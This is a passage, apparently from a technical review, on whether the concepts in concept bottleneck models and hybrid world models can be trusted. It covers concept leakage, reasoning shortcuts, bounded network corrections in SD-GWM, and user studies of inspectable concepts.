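A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from its input and computes its answer from them, so the reader is supposed to be able to explain the answer from the concepts alone. But Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

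Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the name given to a network's output can mislead readers about what information the output carries. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's outputs. The images for this second task contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

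The extra information was in the probabilities. A network might give one image a 3% chance of being a four and another a 0.1% chance. Neither image is likely to be a four, but the probabilities still show how much each resembles one, which helps to identify the digit. This effect, called concept leakage, occurred even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

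Passing only "yes" or "no" across the boundary, as VisualPredicator does, removes much of this extra information, but many yes-or-no answers together can still describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected.

Leakage also means that correcting a concept by hand can make the final answer worse, because the correction removes the extra information along with the mistake (*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

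However, leaked information can be useful. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer depended on three facts, but the model had named concepts for only two. It still scored 0.999 at ranking cases, where 1 is perfect, while a network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) similarly argues that forcing a model to use only its named concepts can reduce its accuracy substantially. But adding the missing concept under its own name would be better for a reader.

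### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should. An engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. In an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. The written rules are correct in both vehicles, but the network applies the term "red light" to pedestrians.

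*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed analysis of such reasoning shortcuts, a term from earlier work. In one experiment, a network read two handwritten digits and a fixed rule added them. Training used 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits, and provided only the correct sums. A network that reads 4 and 8 as 5 and 7 still gets the correct sum, 12.

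Three systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but at most 0.3 on the digits themselves. Someone who saw only the scores for the sums would have thought that the systems could recognize the digits.

Complete data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. A model that has to say whether an odd number of three switches are on can misread two of them and still be right. In a test with every combination of switches, all the accurate models had learned a shortcut. Making each model process every switch separately removed the shortcuts in that test, but wasn't enough to do so in the experiment with 16 pairs.

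Training on a second task that uses the same concepts can greatly help a system learn them correctly. For example, 4 and 8 have the same sum as 5 and 7, but the products are 32 and 35. In a small test, systems trained only on sums scored about zero at recognizing the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored over 98. Similarly, when several different rules in a hybrid world model use the same predicate, misreading it is more likely to produce a visible error.

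Labelling the concepts directly also helps a system learn them, but it can lower the score on actions. On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. With concept labels, it scored 68.2 and 60.5, so a developer who compared only the action scores would have chosen the version that was worse on concepts.

Shortcuts also make explanations unreliable, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The car with the confused network would report that it stopped for a red light when there was none. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, because it relies on what the network classifies as a pedestrian. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding in advance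 whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently for every task.

### Switching the network off and changing its inputs

In an additive hybrid, a tester can set the network's term to zero and run the model again. This shows how much the prediction depends on the network, but the rate written in the code can still be wrong, as in the drug example. If the network outputs a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a jug is full, the tester can fix the output at "yes" and then at "no" to see whether it affects the plan in that situation.

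Changing the network's input shows what the output depends on. For VisualPredicator's questions, two such tests are a blank image and a full jug outside the coffee machine. These tests cover only the changes that someone thinks to try.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. The first replaces the predicted concepts with their true values. If the final answers get worse, the model was relying on something other than the concepts' meaning. The second retrains the model with each image given another image's concept labels, so the labels no longer carry information about the picture or the answer. If the model remains accurate, the information must be reaching the final answer some other way. An older design called LF-CBM leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

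A model can have a low leakage score and still ignore its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with by far the lowest leakage, ECBM, predicted its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Concepts that a model ignores don't explain its answer, so a tester should also check that changing a concept changes the answer.

The network's share of a prediction is easy to measure when the prediction is the sum of the code's and the network's outputs, but a single percentage can mislead. If the code contributes +5 and the network −4, the prediction is 1 because the two contributions mostly cancel. Showing both numbers is clearer. Even a small share can change the outcome near a boundary, where a correction of one centimetre may determine whether a ball clears a wall.

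### A limit declared in advance

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, limit what the network may do before it is trained. Their framework, SD-GWM, represents a system as connected parts, such as measuring stations along a river. At each step, the change in one part is

change = its own rule + written influence of its neighbours + ε × tanh(r ÷ ε)

where r is the network's raw correction and ε is a limit that a person sets. The function tanh leaves small values almost unchanged and levels off at 1. With ε = 0.05, a raw correction of 0.01 passes nearly intact, and a raw correction of 0.5 becomes 0.05. A final step moves impossible results back into the permitted range, for example by raising a negative river flow to zero.

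SD-GWM fits the written parameters and the network separately, so training can't shift effects between them. This partly serves the same purpose as an orthogonality penalty. With the network switched off, the framework reproduced three existing simulations to within rounding error.

In a test with a spring, Wang and colleagues deliberately set the stiffness in the code to 1.5 instead of the correct 2.0. Adding the limited network reduced the error over a rollout from 0.145 to 0.073, but anyone who read the code would still find the wrong stiffness. Removing the limit left the error unchanged, so this test doesn't show much benefit from the limit.

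Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the written parameters and looking for missing connections when a correction keeps the same sign or keeps hitting its limit. Flagging such problems is probably the most useful function of a declared limit. Small corrections can still add up over a long rollout.

The largest test on real data used five stations in the Potomac River basin. The written part described water draining from each stretch of river and arriving downstream after a delay. The table lists errors in cubic feet per second for a calm period and for a longer dataset that included extreme floods. STGCN is a purely neural model.

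| Forecast | Calm, 15 min ahead | Calm, 90 min | With floods, 15 min | With floods, 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.0 | 22.8 | 869.5 | 892.0 |
| SD-GWM, network off | 14.0 | 37.4 | 29.2 | 135.8 |
| SD-GWM, network on | 13.3 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 108.4 |
| STGCN | 74.6 | 96.9 | 1,471.6 | 2,765.8 |

The calm period shows why a tester should compare whole rollouts. Switching the network on reduced the error by about 5% over 15 minutes and by 22% over 90 minutes. Anyone who measured the network's importance over a single step would have badly underestimated it.

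In calm conditions, a forecast of no change was more accurate than SD-GWM. SD-GWM appears far more accurate than that forecast on the dataset with floods, but the result is hard to interpret. The no-change forecast's error should grow as the river has more time to rise or fall, and in the calm period it grew by 76% between 15 and 90 minutes. With floods, it started at 870 and grew by less than 3%, which looks more like a sudden jump or a mismatch in the data than a rising river. Wang and colleagues also caution that the amount of training data and the conditions changed together in this comparison, which covered only one river network.

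The final correction step can hide problems too. In a simulated city flood, about 3% of the model's raw predictions exceeded the system's capacity, but none of the displayed ones did. Readers should also see the uncorrected values, because a physically possible forecast can still be wrong.

### What people do with concepts they can inspect

Researchers rarely test claims of interpretability on readers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests, with 705 people in total. One group sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". The other told apart two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The table shows how often people were right.

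| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts along with the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and none of the overall differences between the three kinds of help was statistically significant. The concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

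People changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, but left most errors alone. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With the emails, where the concepts were more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. More than a third of those who could change concepts never did. Among the sparrow judges, those who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more motivated, although leaving out the inactive participants made no difference with the emails.

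These were classifiers with six concepts, and neither study tested a code world model. The claim that people can predict or repair such a model by reading it still rests mainly on argument and on examples chosen by the model's developers. A programmer may spend hours on a code world model, rather than seconds on a picture as in these studies, but has to foresee many steps of interacting rules, often without an image to compare them with.

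### Narrowing the search for an error

Even if nobody can read the whole model, the readable part can help locate a fault. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting six kinds of fault in a simulated system, including wrong parameters, missing connections and wrong delays. Because SD-GWM records what each component contributes at every step, a program could try a repair on each candidate and check which one reduced the error most. This method ranked the right fault first every time. Ranking the candidates by the size of their errors put it first only a third of the time, though always in the top three, and random ranking put it first 10% of the time.

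The perfect score probably depends on having the right repair among the candidates, which isn't guaranteed for real faults. But a simpler version works at any boundary where somebody can obtain the true value. If a robot spills coffee, an engineer can replace the network's answer to "is the jug full?" with the correct one and rerun the plan. If the plan now works, the network was at fault. If it still fails, the engineer can look for an error in the rules. A single neural model that goes from camera to action has no such intermediate answer to replace.

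This helps only after a prediction has failed. Before the first collision, nothing in the cart program shows that it is missing a wall. After that, every failed prediction is at x = 8, and the fix takes two lines of code.
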